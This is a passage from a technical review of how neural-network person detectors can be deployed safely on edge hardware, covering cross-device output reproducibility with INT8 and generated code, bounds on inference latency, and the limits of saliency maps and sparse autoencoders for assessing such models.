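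$$0.053 + e \le 0.07, \quad \text{or} \quad e \le 0.017.$$

Another, stricter accuracy measure allowed a change of only 0.008. When the researchers ran the network as FP32 code on an embedded processor, the largest change in 4,288 samples was 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that limit. A version in BF16, a 16-bit format with very few digits, failed because its largest change was 0.02. As with the margin bound, these are only the largest changes found in tests.

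The same budget limits how much two boards can differ. If each stays within $e$ of the trained model, they stay within $2e$ of each other, which is the kind of figure the bound requires.

In a later paper on the same application, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target, requiring the deployed output to be identical to the trained model's. This is more realistic for their network than for one that processes camera images, because theirs is small and takes only 14 flight measurements at 25 moments as input. They also replaced the network's sigmoid function, which needs an exponential, with one that clips values to the range 0 to 1. They did this for speed and to keep numbers within a known range, but it also helps repeatability because clipping involves no rounding. Pärnamaa and colleagues had the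 same issue with activation functions on Apple's neural accelerator, where only ReLU and a close variant gave exact results among the common functions they tried. The accelerator approximated others with short line segments.

### Generating static code

A code generator turns the network into an ordinary program before release, so the runtime no longer chooses the kernels. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes ONERA's generator of the same name, which reads a trained network and writes a C routine for each layer. The finished program runs these routines in a fixed sequence. The user chooses how to calculate convolutions, for instance with six nested loops or as a matrix multiplication. According to the instructions supplied with ONERA's code, a second tool then compares the program's outputs with those of the training framework.

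The program performs known operations in a known order, but this does not guarantee identical bytes, because the compiler can still introduce fused instructions, for example. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, promise only that the program's outputs stay within numerical error of the trained model's. Valot and Fabre's team turned compiler optimization off when they tested ACETONE on a second helicopter network, and the outputs again stayed within 0.0000007.

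ACETONE originally used one processor core. The 2026 extension spreads the layers over several cores according to a schedule fixed in advance. Each layer's routine stays the same, so, unlike in the cloud tests by Schlögl and colleagues, the order of additions within a layer should not depend on the number of cores. On four cores, the worst-case number of processor cycles for an image classifier fell by only 8%, because its two largest convolutions came before the part that could run in parallel.

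The method also restricts which networks an engineer can use. ACETONE handles only networks that pass data straight from input to output, so Valot and Fabre's team had to model the weight estimator, which feeds its own earlier results back in, by hand. The generated code runs on CPUs, not neural accelerators. Someone also has to convert the network into a form the generator accepts.

That conversion often goes through ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks between tools. Valot and Fabre's team found that ONNX leaves out critical details of some operations and does not define what happens when a number exceeds the range of its format. Two correct readings of the same file can therefore produce different programs. A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version for safety-related systems. In January 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*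 called the group "still embryonic". By 2026 the group had initial results, which Jenn presented along with its aims and method in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE electronics conference.

The most concrete result so far is a public collection of code, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For each operation it covers, it gives a readable description, a machine-checkable mathematical definition, and an implementation with a computer-checked proof that it matches the definition. A tool generates C code from the implementation. The collection covers only some of ONNX's operations, and its one complete network is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than an image detector. Critical Software, a company in the group, says it is helping to define the profile. An engineer in late 2026 can use these definitions as a model for a specification, but can't yet rely on them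 for a whole detector.

### Why integer sums agree

Integer addition is exact, so it avoids the rounding problem and the order of additions doesn't affect the result. For example, (7 + 4) − 5 and 7 + (4 − 5) both equal 6.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested how far this helps on ARM processors, which most edge devices use. In FP32, switching kernels on a Raspberry Pi 5 had changed the output bytes for all 1,000 images but none of the labels. The researchers converted the same small network to INT8 and ran it with both sets of kernels on the Pi 5, and with the default set on three older boards. Each image produced the same output bytes in all five configurations, across 5,000 outputs in total.

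They then compared the two sets of kernels layer by layer to find the reason. In FP32, the outputs already differed after the first convolution. When the researchers rounded only the input image to INT8 steps, the first convolution matched exactly, but the second differed again. They conclude that every layer needs rounded inputs. Rounded inputs can't be the full explanation, because the weights in that trial were still FP32, so the sum of the products still depends on the order of addition. The extra rounding step may have caused both configurations to use the same kernel for the first layer, but the researchers did not trace which kernels the runtime used.

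Their second experiment is more convincing. They ran INT8 versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, two widely used image classifiers, on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Raspberry Pi 4, whose processors have different instructions for INT8 sums. Across 500 images per network, every output matched byte for byte. For 50 of the images, they also compared all the intermediate results they could read, including the raw integer totals, and found no differences, so the agreement did not come from rounding that hid earlier errors.

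The result is informative only if the two boards ran different kernels, and the evidence for that is indirect. On the newer processor, ResNet50V2 ran 5.04 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, which is consistent with that processor's special instruction. On the older processor, the two formats reportedly took about the same time, but the researchers give the FP32 time only approximately and don't list an FP32 run on that processor among their test conditions.

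The arithmetic supports the finding as long as the total fits into its register. Each output of a convolution is a sum of $K$ products of an activation (a number from the previous layer) and a weight. INT8 activations run from −128 to 127, and the kernels in this study keep weights between −127 and 127. No product can therefore be larger in size than 128 × 127 = 16,256. A 32-bit register holds totals up to 2,147,483,647, so there is no overflow if

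$$K \le \left\lfloor \frac{2{,}147{,}483{,}647}{16{,}256} \right\rfloor = 132{,}104.$$

ResNet50V2 has at most 2,048 channels in a layer. Even a 3-by-3 filter across all of them would need only 18,432 products.

The limit on the weights also matters at an earlier step, when the older processor's kernel adds two products in a 16-bit register, which holds at most 32,767. Two products of 16,256 add up to 32,512, which fits. If weights could be −128, two products of 16,384 would add up to 32,768, which exceeds the register's maximum by one.

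### Where saturation brings the order back

Intel and AMD's x86 processors can also add pairs of products in 16 bits, but one common instruction treats the activations as numbers from 0 to 255. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give this example:

$$200 \times 90 + 210 \times 90 = 18{,}000 + 18{,}900 = 36{,}900.$$

This exceeds 32,767, so the processor stores 32,767 and discards the rest, which is called saturation. From then on, the result depends on which products the kernel pairs. Suppose the next two products are −10,000 and −5,000, so that the correct total is 21,900. A kernel that pairs the products in the order given gets

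$$32{,}767 - 15{,}000 = 17{,}767.$$

A kernel that pairs 18,000 with −10,000 and 18,900 with −5,000 never reaches the limit:

$$8{,}000 + 13{,}900 = 21{,}900.$$

Newer Intel processors avoid the problem with an instruction that adds directly into 32 bits. For older ones, Intel's documentation describes a workaround that halves the weights. If no weight exceeds 64 in magnitude, two products sum to at most 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640, which fits in 16 bits. Halving the weights loses some of their precision.

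Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra worked this out from the instruction's definition and did not run INT8 models on x86 processors. They also use saturation to reconcile their result with the many equivalence classes that Schlögl and colleagues found, but saturation can't have caused those classes because they came from FP32 models, which never use this instruction. Saturation is a separate reason to test INT8 models on x86 boards.

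### Why accelerators still disagree

Besides computing exact sums, a device running an INT8 model has to turn the input into integers, scale each layer's total back to 8 bits and convert the final result into ordinary numbers. In tests by Pärnamaa and colleagues, no two vendors' GPUs or neural accelerators gave matching results for a single INT8 layer, which suggests that these conversions cause much of the difference. On CPUs, the same layer gave matching results on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm chips when all three used ONNX Runtime with 32-bit inputs and outputs, which is consistent with the ARM results.

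To isolate the cause, the researchers removed the convolution and tested a layer that only converted numbers to INT8 and back. The results still differed, and two details of the conversion can explain why. One is the rounding rule. With a scale of 0.02, the value 0.513 corresponds to 25.65 steps. A device that rounds to the nearest integer stores 26, while one that drops the decimals stores 25. ONNX Runtime appeared to drop them in its 16-bit models.

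The precision of the calculation also matters. In FP32, a result of 100.52 steps rounds to 101. In FP16, the 16-bit format that most neural accelerators use, numbers of this size are one-sixteenth apart, so the device stores the result as 100.5 before rounding it to a whole number. The usual rule rounds ties to the even number, which is 100, but a chip that rounds ties upwards would produce 101.

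INT8 can make differences larger because a tiny disagreement near a rounding boundary becomes a whole step, and the next layer then starts from different integers. In the single-layer tests, the typical difference between the Apple and Intel accelerators was about 0.009 in INT8 but only 0.0001 in FP16. Pärnamaa and colleagues add that some accelerators, including older ones from Apple, imitate INT8 with FP16. They expect the rescaling between layers to have the same problems, though they did not test it separately.

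In their view, none of this is inherent to INT8. Vendors could agree on one rounding rule, one precision and one order of operations, or store the scales as integers and avoid floating-point numbers. They expect such a standard to take time, so they designed their video system to work without one. The sending device transmits the table positions that both devices previously had to calculate. This reduced the system's data savings over a standard hardware encoder from 68.6% to 54.5%.

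The scales must also be fixed before release. Some runtimes instead calculate them from the inputs they are processing, which is called dynamic quantization. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that the outputs of a text model with dynamic INT8 changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the same batch.

### Detecting a silent fallback

All of these methods depend on the engineer knowing which kernels run. In the trial where the runtime silently used its default kernels, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had meant to compare those kernels with XNNPACK, a library of optimized ARM kernels. They excluded the trial because they had compared the default kernels with themselves. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have seen perfect agreement and might have concluded that the choice of kernels made no difference.

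Such a fallback appears in the records of each run, but not in the list that the runtime shows when it loads the model. Comparing run times is a second check. If the INT8 model is no faster than the FP32 version on a processor with a fast INT8 instruction, the runtime may not be using that instruction. Counting the instructions the processor executes would be more direct, but the researchers did not do this.

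A compiler can also change the test itself. When Pärnamaa and colleagues ran their conversion-only layer on the Qualcomm accelerator, the software apparently removed the layer as unnecessary, which made the result useless. A good precaution is to include an input for which only the intended calculation gives the known answer. With a scale of 0.02, for example, that layer should turn 0.513 into 0.52. If the output is still 0.513, the conversion did not happen.

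In operation, the safest response to a fallback is usually to refuse to start. One version of the runtime in the ARM study crashed immediately on the three older boards, which lacked instructions it needed. The crash was inconvenient, but it made the failure obvious.

### What INT8 changes

Converting a model to INT8 makes its outputs match across processors, but some still differ from those of the FP32 original. In the ARM study, the top prediction changed on 40 of 500 images for MobileNetV2 (8.0%) and on 34 of 500 for ResNet50V2 (6.8%). These changes were identical on both processors, so the hardware did not contribute to them.

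These figures count changed answers, not lost accuracy. Some changes may correct a wrong answer, and others may replace one wrong answer with another. But because the answers change, test results for the FP32 model no longer describe the model in the field, and the engineer has to repeat the safety tests with the INT8 version.

Most changes probably affect images on which the model was already unsure. For the study's small network, 27 of 1,000 labels changed, and the FP32 model's average confidence on those images was 0.42, compared with 0.83 overall. If the system had ignored every answer with confidence below 0.5, no labels would have changed on these images. A person detector, however, would have to treat such images as a reason to slow down or stop rather than ignore them.

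INT8 also made the models faster on the Raspberry Pi 5. The typical time per image fell from 12.8 to 4.8 milliseconds for MobileNetV2 and from 149 to 30 milliseconds for ResNet50V2.

### Choosing for a mixed fleet

For the invented fleet, with its two types of board, the choices compare as follows:

| Method | What it can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pinned stack | Identical bytes, if each board repeats its own results | 500 new boards, and a new comparison after every software update |
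| Fixed order in FP32 | Identical bytes, if compilers and processors also round alike | Special kernels for both boards, probably slower ones |
| INT8 with fixed scales | Identical bytes, if sums are exact and conversions round alike | New safety tests, because some answers change |
| Generated static code | Known operations in a known order, with very small differences | No neural accelerator, and fewer types of network |

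An engineer can combine these methods, for example by generating static code that uses only integers. If both boards have ARM processors, INT8 on the CPU is probably the easiest place to start. If one board has a neural accelerator, the engineer should expect two equivalence classes and may do better to set a tolerance and test both boards.

Two processors can produce identical outputs but take different amounts of time. In the ARM study, ResNet50V2 took about 30 milliseconds on the newer processor and 138 on the older one. The hypothetical fleet has a limit of 100 milliseconds, so the half of its vehicles with the older processor would get the correct output too late.

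### Identical copies share every fault

Even with bit-identical outputs, every vehicle in the invented fleet would still miss the person in the white coat. Keeping the small differences between boards would not protect anyone either, because they change only borderline answers. A second check is useful only if it fails in different situations from the first, as another type of sensor might.

In December 2025, the driverless taxi operator Waymo filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It covered more than 3,000 vehicles whose software could let them drive past a stopped school bus. The recall concerned the driving software as a whole, so it is not evidence about any particular neural network. The fault was present in every vehicle that ran the affected software, whereas a human driver who misjudges a school bus is only one driver.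 The remedy was a software update, which also reaches every vehicle, along with any new mistake it contains.

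## Bounding the time each answer takes

A detector can recognise a person correctly and still contribute to a collision if its answer arrives after the vehicle should have started braking. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed responses, faults and wrong decisions as possible causes of catastrophe in autonomous vehicles. Suppose the vehicles in the invented warehouse example travel at 2 metres a second. A vehicle covers 20 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds allowed for each image. If the answer takes 600 milliseconds, the vehicle covers 1.2 metres, which may be more than the distance left to the person.

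### What to measure

A deadline is the latest time at which an answer is still useful. Latency is the time an answer takes, and jitter is how much latency varies from one answer to the next. The 99th-percentile latency, or P99, is the time within which 99% of answers arrive, but it doesn't measure how long the other 1% take. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program could take on a given computer, for any input and any state of the hardware. The longest time measured in a test is usually shorter than the WCET, because the test may not have included the worst combination of input and hardware state.

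Planning for the worst case wastes computing time. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) reports that LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, took less than 160 milliseconds in more than 95% of runs but about 340 in its slowest. A scheduler that reserved 340 milliseconds for every image would leave more than half of that time unused on most of them.

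### Work that depends on the scene

A detector prepares the image, runs the network and turns its output into a list of objects. *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) models these three stages separately because the preparation time varies with the image's size. An engineer can remove that variation by fixing the camera's resolution.

The network's running time is comparatively regular because the number of multiplications does not depend on what is in the picture. Alcon and colleagues note that some processors skip multiplications by zero, so the time can vary with the values. This variation is small because the weights never change and successive images are similar. Alcon and colleagues expect more variation from future sensors that report only the parts of a scene that have changed.

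The time the last stage takes often depends on how many objects the model detects. Liu and colleagues measured this correlation for several detectors on Nvidia's Jetson edge boards. It was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one. It was 0.43 for YOLOv3, which checks a fixed set of boxes in one pass. Discarding overlapping boxes also takes longer in a crowded scene, because the software handles them one after another. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a newer detector that omits this step.

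Liu and colleagues also added artificial rain to their images. The average time for Faster R-CNN fell from 321 milliseconds in dry weather to 309 in the heaviest rain, because the detector found fewer objects in the same scenes. A timing test in bad weather can therefore show shorter times because the detector is missing objects.

Alcon and colleagues measured what happens in a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo. They recorded 35 seconds of simulated driving and replayed the recording 1,000 times on a desktop computer with an Nvidia GPU. For each run, they calculated the average time that three parts of the software took per message:

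| Part of the software | Average time per message, across runs |
|---|---|
| Prediction of how others will move | 7.0–8.1 ms |
| Obstacle detection from lidar (laser scanner) data | 23–30 ms |
| Planning of the vehicle's path | 35–61 ms |

The first two rely on neural networks, while the planner, whose time varied most, uses mainly hand-written rules and thresholds. This is consistent with the networks' running time being steadier, although the researchers did not time the networks separately from the code around them. Every replay used the same recording, so the scene did not cause the differences. Interference within the computer is a more likely cause than randomness in the models, which the researchers partly blame even though they state that Apollo's networks are deterministic.

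### Competition on a shared chip

The CPU and GPU on an edge chip usually share a memory controller and main memory, so other programs on the vehicle, such as navigation or logging, can slow the detector down even if they never access its data.

Another program can slow the detector by using the memory at the same time. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, ran MobileNetV2 on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small edge board. A light memory load raised the average P99 from 1.28 to 1.61 milliseconds, and the slowest answer took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 3.9. Programs also compete for caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. If another program pushes the detector's data out of the cache, the detector has to fetch it again from main memory.

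The operating system's scheduler, which decides when each program runs, also adds variation. Liu and colleagues ran YOLOv3 under a real-time version of Linux with four scheduling policies. Under three of them, the standard deviation of its latency was 2% of the average when YOLOv3 ran alone and about 15% when a second network competed for the processor. The fourth policy, which gives priority to the task with the earliest deadline, produced at least 13% even when YOLOv3 ran alone. The researchers suggest this happened because the scheduler lets a task continue after its deadline has passed.

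A chip that gets too hot or draws too much power slows its clock, and at half speed a calculation that normally takes 60 milliseconds takes about 120. The memory has its own clock, which also affects timing. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, tested software on a Jetson Orin that saves energy by choosing the slowest clock speeds that should still meet the deadline. A version that accounted for only the GPU's clock missed 25–28% of tight deadlines, while one that also accounted for the memory clock missed at most 0.9%.

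### One network on two parts of the same chip

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* shows how far timing can deteriorate while the outputs stay the same. Its author, Akul Swami, ran MobileNetV2 on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, using 16-bit numbers and Nvidia's TensorRT software, and on its six-core CPU, using 32-bit numbers and ONNX Runtime. Both setups processed the same 500 images ten times under each condition, with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The combined-load condition kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, maintained four Bluetooth connections and wrote to disk.

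| Added load | GPU average | GPU P99 | CPU average | CPU P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% busy | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 75% busy | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Combined | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

Across all 107,500 inferences in the study, no score moved by more than 0.025 from its value without load, and the top choices differed by less than 1%. A test of the answers alone would have passed both versions. The average time would also have been misleading, because with the CPU 25% busy it was a third of the deadline, yet more than one answer in 100 was late.

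Under the combined load, the average time per answer was over the deadline. So was the 75th percentile, which means at least a quarter of the answers were late. Swami (2026) understates the problem in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, a magazine article about the test, by writing that one inference in a hundred is slow enough to break the control loop.

The article also attributes the gap mainly to the GPU's isolation from other programs. The experiment can't establish this, because the two versions also differed in software and number format, as the original paper acknowledges. The GPU timings included image preparation and the CPU timings did not, which if anything favoured the CPU. Swami works for Varian, a medical device company owned by Siemens Healthineers, but did the study independently. Swami also has an interest in the result, having proposed the study's stability metric and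 an acceptance test for medical devices based on that metric.

These times may not hold on other devices. In a follow-up, Swami and Chougule ran the same network and runtime on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano and measured an average of 171 milliseconds without added load, almost twelve times the earlier figure. Different power settings or thread counts might explain part of the gap. In one run under memory load, the detector had little jitter. Nearly every answer took about 198 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 3.5, so every answer would have missed a 100-millisecond deadline.

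They also checked the software's clock with an external recorder, which registered a pulse on one of the board's pins for each inference. In three runs with heavy disk writing, the software logged all 100 inferences, but the recorder captured about 60 in the second run and none in the other two. The fault may have been in the recorder or the pin, so the logged times were not necessarily wrong, but an engineer should not rely on a single clock under the conditions that most need testing.

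### Three ways to set a bound

**Static analysis** calculates a bound from the program without running it. The tool finds the longest path through the code and uses a model of the processor to work out how long that path can take. Neural networks suit this method because their loops run a known number of times. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues applied the OTAWA tool to each layer of the C code from ACETONE and added up the results. Where cores have to wait for each other, the bound uses the time of the slowest one. If one core needs up to 30 milliseconds to reach the waiting point and another needs up to 45, and the remaining work takes up to 20, the bound is 65 milliseconds.

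The bound is valid only if the model matches the processor and includes any waiting for shared memory. The researchers analysed the code for a different ARM processor because OTAWA had no model of their chip. Their results can show which arrangement of the work is faster but do not bound the time on the real chip. Modern GPUs are even harder to model, partly because manufacturers publish few details of how they work.

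**Measurement-based probabilistic analysis** starts from recorded times and estimates how often much longer ones will occur. A common method fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the times above a high threshold $u$. If a share $p_u$ of all times exceeds $u$, the probability that an answer takes longer than $t$ is

$$\Pr(T > t) = p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

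where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. If $\xi$ is negative, the times have an upper limit, and if it is positive, they do not.

A small error in $\xi$ can greatly change the estimated probability of a late answer. Suppose 5% of the invented detector's answers take more than 80 milliseconds and $\sigma$ is 2. With $\xi = -0.1$, no answer takes longer than 100 milliseconds. With $\xi = 0.1$, the probability of exceeding 100 milliseconds is $0.05 \times 2^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, which is nearly two late answers an hour for each vehicle.

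*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applies this method to a radar system that estimates people's poses. The fits, each to 10,000 frames, gave $\xi$ between −0.12 and −0.08. The estimated times that only one frame in a million would exceed were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds longer than the system's simpler bound, which adds 5% to the 99.9th percentile. The paper calls the 5% margin conservative, but by this estimate it was slightly too small for a one-in-a-million target. The paper also states that its guarantee is based on testing, not proof.

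The method usually assumes that execution times are independent and come from the same distribution. *Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* (2025) acknowledges that real execution times often violate this, and justifies the assumption by using a deliberately pessimistic distribution. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) studies a program that aligns lidar scans, a common way for a vehicle to work out its position. It found correlations as high as 0.74 between times within a session, and rejected the fitted curves because of this dependence or because the fit failed. Test conditions also have to represent those in operation, as *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. For example, times from a cool, lightly loaded board can't predict those of a hot, busy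 one.

**Isolation** reserves cores, cache space or memory bandwidth for the detector. This reduces interference, which makes the other two methods more reliable, but it does not produce a bound by itself. It depends on separating everything that can slow the detector down, including easily overlooked resources.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested Nvidia's Green Contexts, which assign part of the GPU's processing units to each program but leave the memory shared. On a Jetson Orin Nano, two networks in separate partitions still made each other's answers late. Together they pushed the board close to its power limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock fell to roughly half speed. On the larger Orin AGX, which allows up to 50 watts, isolation was nearly ideal. On Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU, a stricter method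 that also divides the memory did not prevent every late answer either.

Isolation also has a cost. With half of the Orin Nano's GPU, MobileNetV2 could reliably process 79 images a second instead of 134.

The CPU can still cause delays when the network runs on the GPU, because it normally starts each calculation and waits for the result. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, moved the whole loop onto the GPU, which reduced jitter from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds in a camera-to-display test. The researchers work for Nvidia, which makes both the hardware and the software framework.

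For the hypothetical fleet, an engineer would probably do best to isolate the detector, fix the clocks at a speed the board can sustain on the hottest day, and measure under the heaviest realistic load. The test needs to be long. In Swami's study, each version processed 5,000 images under the combined load. Even if none of the GPU's answers were late and the images counted as independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.06% of its answers are late. For the fleet's detector, that could still mean 22 late answers an hour.

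### When late answers come together

Swami's proposed acceptance test requires a P99 no longer than the deadline, so a detector could pass with 1% of its answers late. Each vehicle in the invented fleet processes 36,000 images an hour, so 1% would be 360 late answers an hour.

The P99 can be the same whether late answers come singly or in bursts. Suppose the vehicle discards each late answer and waits for the next one. If late answers come singly, one comes about every 10 seconds, and the gap between usable answers grows from 100 to 200 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 40 centimetres. If they come in bursts of five, there are 72 bursts an hour, and each leaves a gap of 600 milliseconds, or 1.2 metres of travel.

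If late answers were independent, the probability that any five consecutive images all got late answers would be $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion, and this would happen about seven times a year across the whole fleet. But many causes of delay last much longer than it takes to process one image. A board that overheats and halves its clock for a minute could produce 600 late answers in a row.

One slow answer can also delay the next. In one of Apollo's replays, Alcon and colleagues found that the software took unusually long to process one lidar message, so it started the next one late. That message also took a long time, and because the buffer held only one message, newer data overwrote the two that followed before the software could process them. The software then stopped losing messages but still processed each one later than before, so its information about the road was out of date. Across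 the 1,000 replays, it processed between 512 and 535 lidar messages per replay. The problem wasn't visible in the average processing time, which was at most 30 milliseconds, while a new message arrived about every 65.

Alcon and colleagues therefore recommend recording how many messages the software drops, how old the data is when used, and how long each part waits between runs. A log should also include the largest number of late answers in a row, and the timing requirement can limit that number. For example, a rule that allows at most one late answer in any ten consecutive images would permit up to 3,600 an hour, ten times as many as in the 1% case. But the vehicle would never go more than 200 milliseconds without a new answer. If the 360 late answers in the 1% case came in bursts of five, it would go 600 milliseconds without one, 72 times an hour.

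## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be read

Even if every vehicle gives the same answer on time, an assessor still has to judge how the detector will handle untested images. The detector's reasoning isn't written in code that the assessor can read, so this judgment has to rest on a limited number of tests.

### What the assessor loses

Suppose a vehicle must stop for any person in its path. Engineers write a general requirement for the detector, such as "find people in the image", and collect labelled images. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that these images become the real specification. If none of them shows a person kneeling, the specification leaves out kneeling people. An assessor can't find this omission by inspecting the weights, because no single weight represents kneeling people.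 Training adjusts all the weights together, and each affects the scores of many images.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests execute, also loses most of its value. The C code from a generator such as ACETONE consists mainly of multiply-and-add loops that run in full for every image, so a single image can execute nearly every line. Different images activate different parts of the network, however. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 1,000 of them have $2^{1000}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{301}$. Many of these can never occur, but tests could still cover only a tiny share of the rest.

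Static analysis can still prove that the program never crashes, but Adelard notes that testers mostly have to treat the trained model as a black box. They also can't assume that it behaves similarly on inputs that fall between the ones they tested. If the detector finds a person at 4 metres and at 6 metres, it may miss the same person at 5.

### Heatmaps, neurons and concepts

Interpretability methods try to recover some of this lost understanding. The most common ones produce saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the score for image $x$, the brightness of the map at pixel $i$ is

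$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

or how quickly the score changes when that pixel changes slightly.

Grad-CAM, another popular method, gives a coarser picture. The last convolution in a network produces a stack of small maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $\alpha_k$, equal to the average gradient of the score across that map, and computes

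$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

If two maps are weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a location where their values are 4 and 3 gets 1.4. A location where their values are 1 and 4 gets 0, because negative sums are set to 0. Occlusion methods, which need no gradients, cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls.

A heatmap can show that a detector's evidence for "person" lies in an orange safety vest, but not whether the detector is responding to the colour, the reflective strips or the shape of the torso.

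In feature visualization, a program starts with random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly, until a pattern emerges. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as the simple filters for stripes and edges that researchers found in the early layers of Inception, an image classifier. *ESSI* (2026) describes such neurons as exceptions, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

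Sparse autoencoders try to separate those concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal numbers $e$ as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

$$e \approx \sum_k z_k d_k, \quad \text{with most } z_k = 0.$$

Ideally, each entry $d_k$ corresponds to one concept, such as "striped" or "leg". An engineer could then see which concepts were active when the detector missed a person, or suppress a concept and check whether its output changes.

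### Explanations that do not depend on the model

A heatmap that highlights the right object is easy to believe, even if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, barely changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps did change.

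In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a model.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other, integrated gradients, does something similar along a path from a blank image to the input. Randomizing the weights scrambled the signs in these maps but left the outline of a bird visible. The much simplified detector with weights of +0.001 and −0.001 shows how this can happen. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and ignoring the sign produces a dim copy of the photograph, whichever weights are positive.

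*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, and an engineer could do the same before relying on heatmaps from a person detector.

More recent work suggests that passing one such test is not enough. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven explanation methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In its example of a malignant scan, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. The researchers then removed patches from the test images, starting with those each method's map ranked as most important, and measured the network's average confidence during the removal. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a low average.

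| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches hidden from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the researchers blacked out patches of the scans, the maps from HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did no better than a random order. When they made the network ignore the patches, the same maps did clearly better than random. The researchers prefer the second test because blacking out patches produces images unlike those the network was trained on. The study covers one task, and its network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

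Which saliency method works best also depends on the network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight vision models, including compact ones for edge devices. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to one another. Grad-CAM and related methods scored well when the test checked only whether highlights fell inside a box around the object. Comparing the highlights with the object's exact outline showed that these methods scored well mostly because the box test was too easy.

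Concept analysis has similar problems. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching concept switched on or off. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that established measures of interpretability for vision models did not agree with one another or with a score they had validated in a user study.

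*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true concepts were known. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those concepts, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's internal numbers fairly well and still list the wrong concepts.

### The best use is finding shortcuts

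Interpretability is most useful for finding shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the right answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that ordinary tests miss them because the test images often contain the same cues as the training images, so accuracy stays high.

Suppose everyone in the invented fleet's training and test images wears an orange vest. If many heatmaps highlight the vest, the engineer has a good reason to photograph people without one and run the detector on those photographs. That test, rather than the heatmaps, will show whether the detector misses people without vests.

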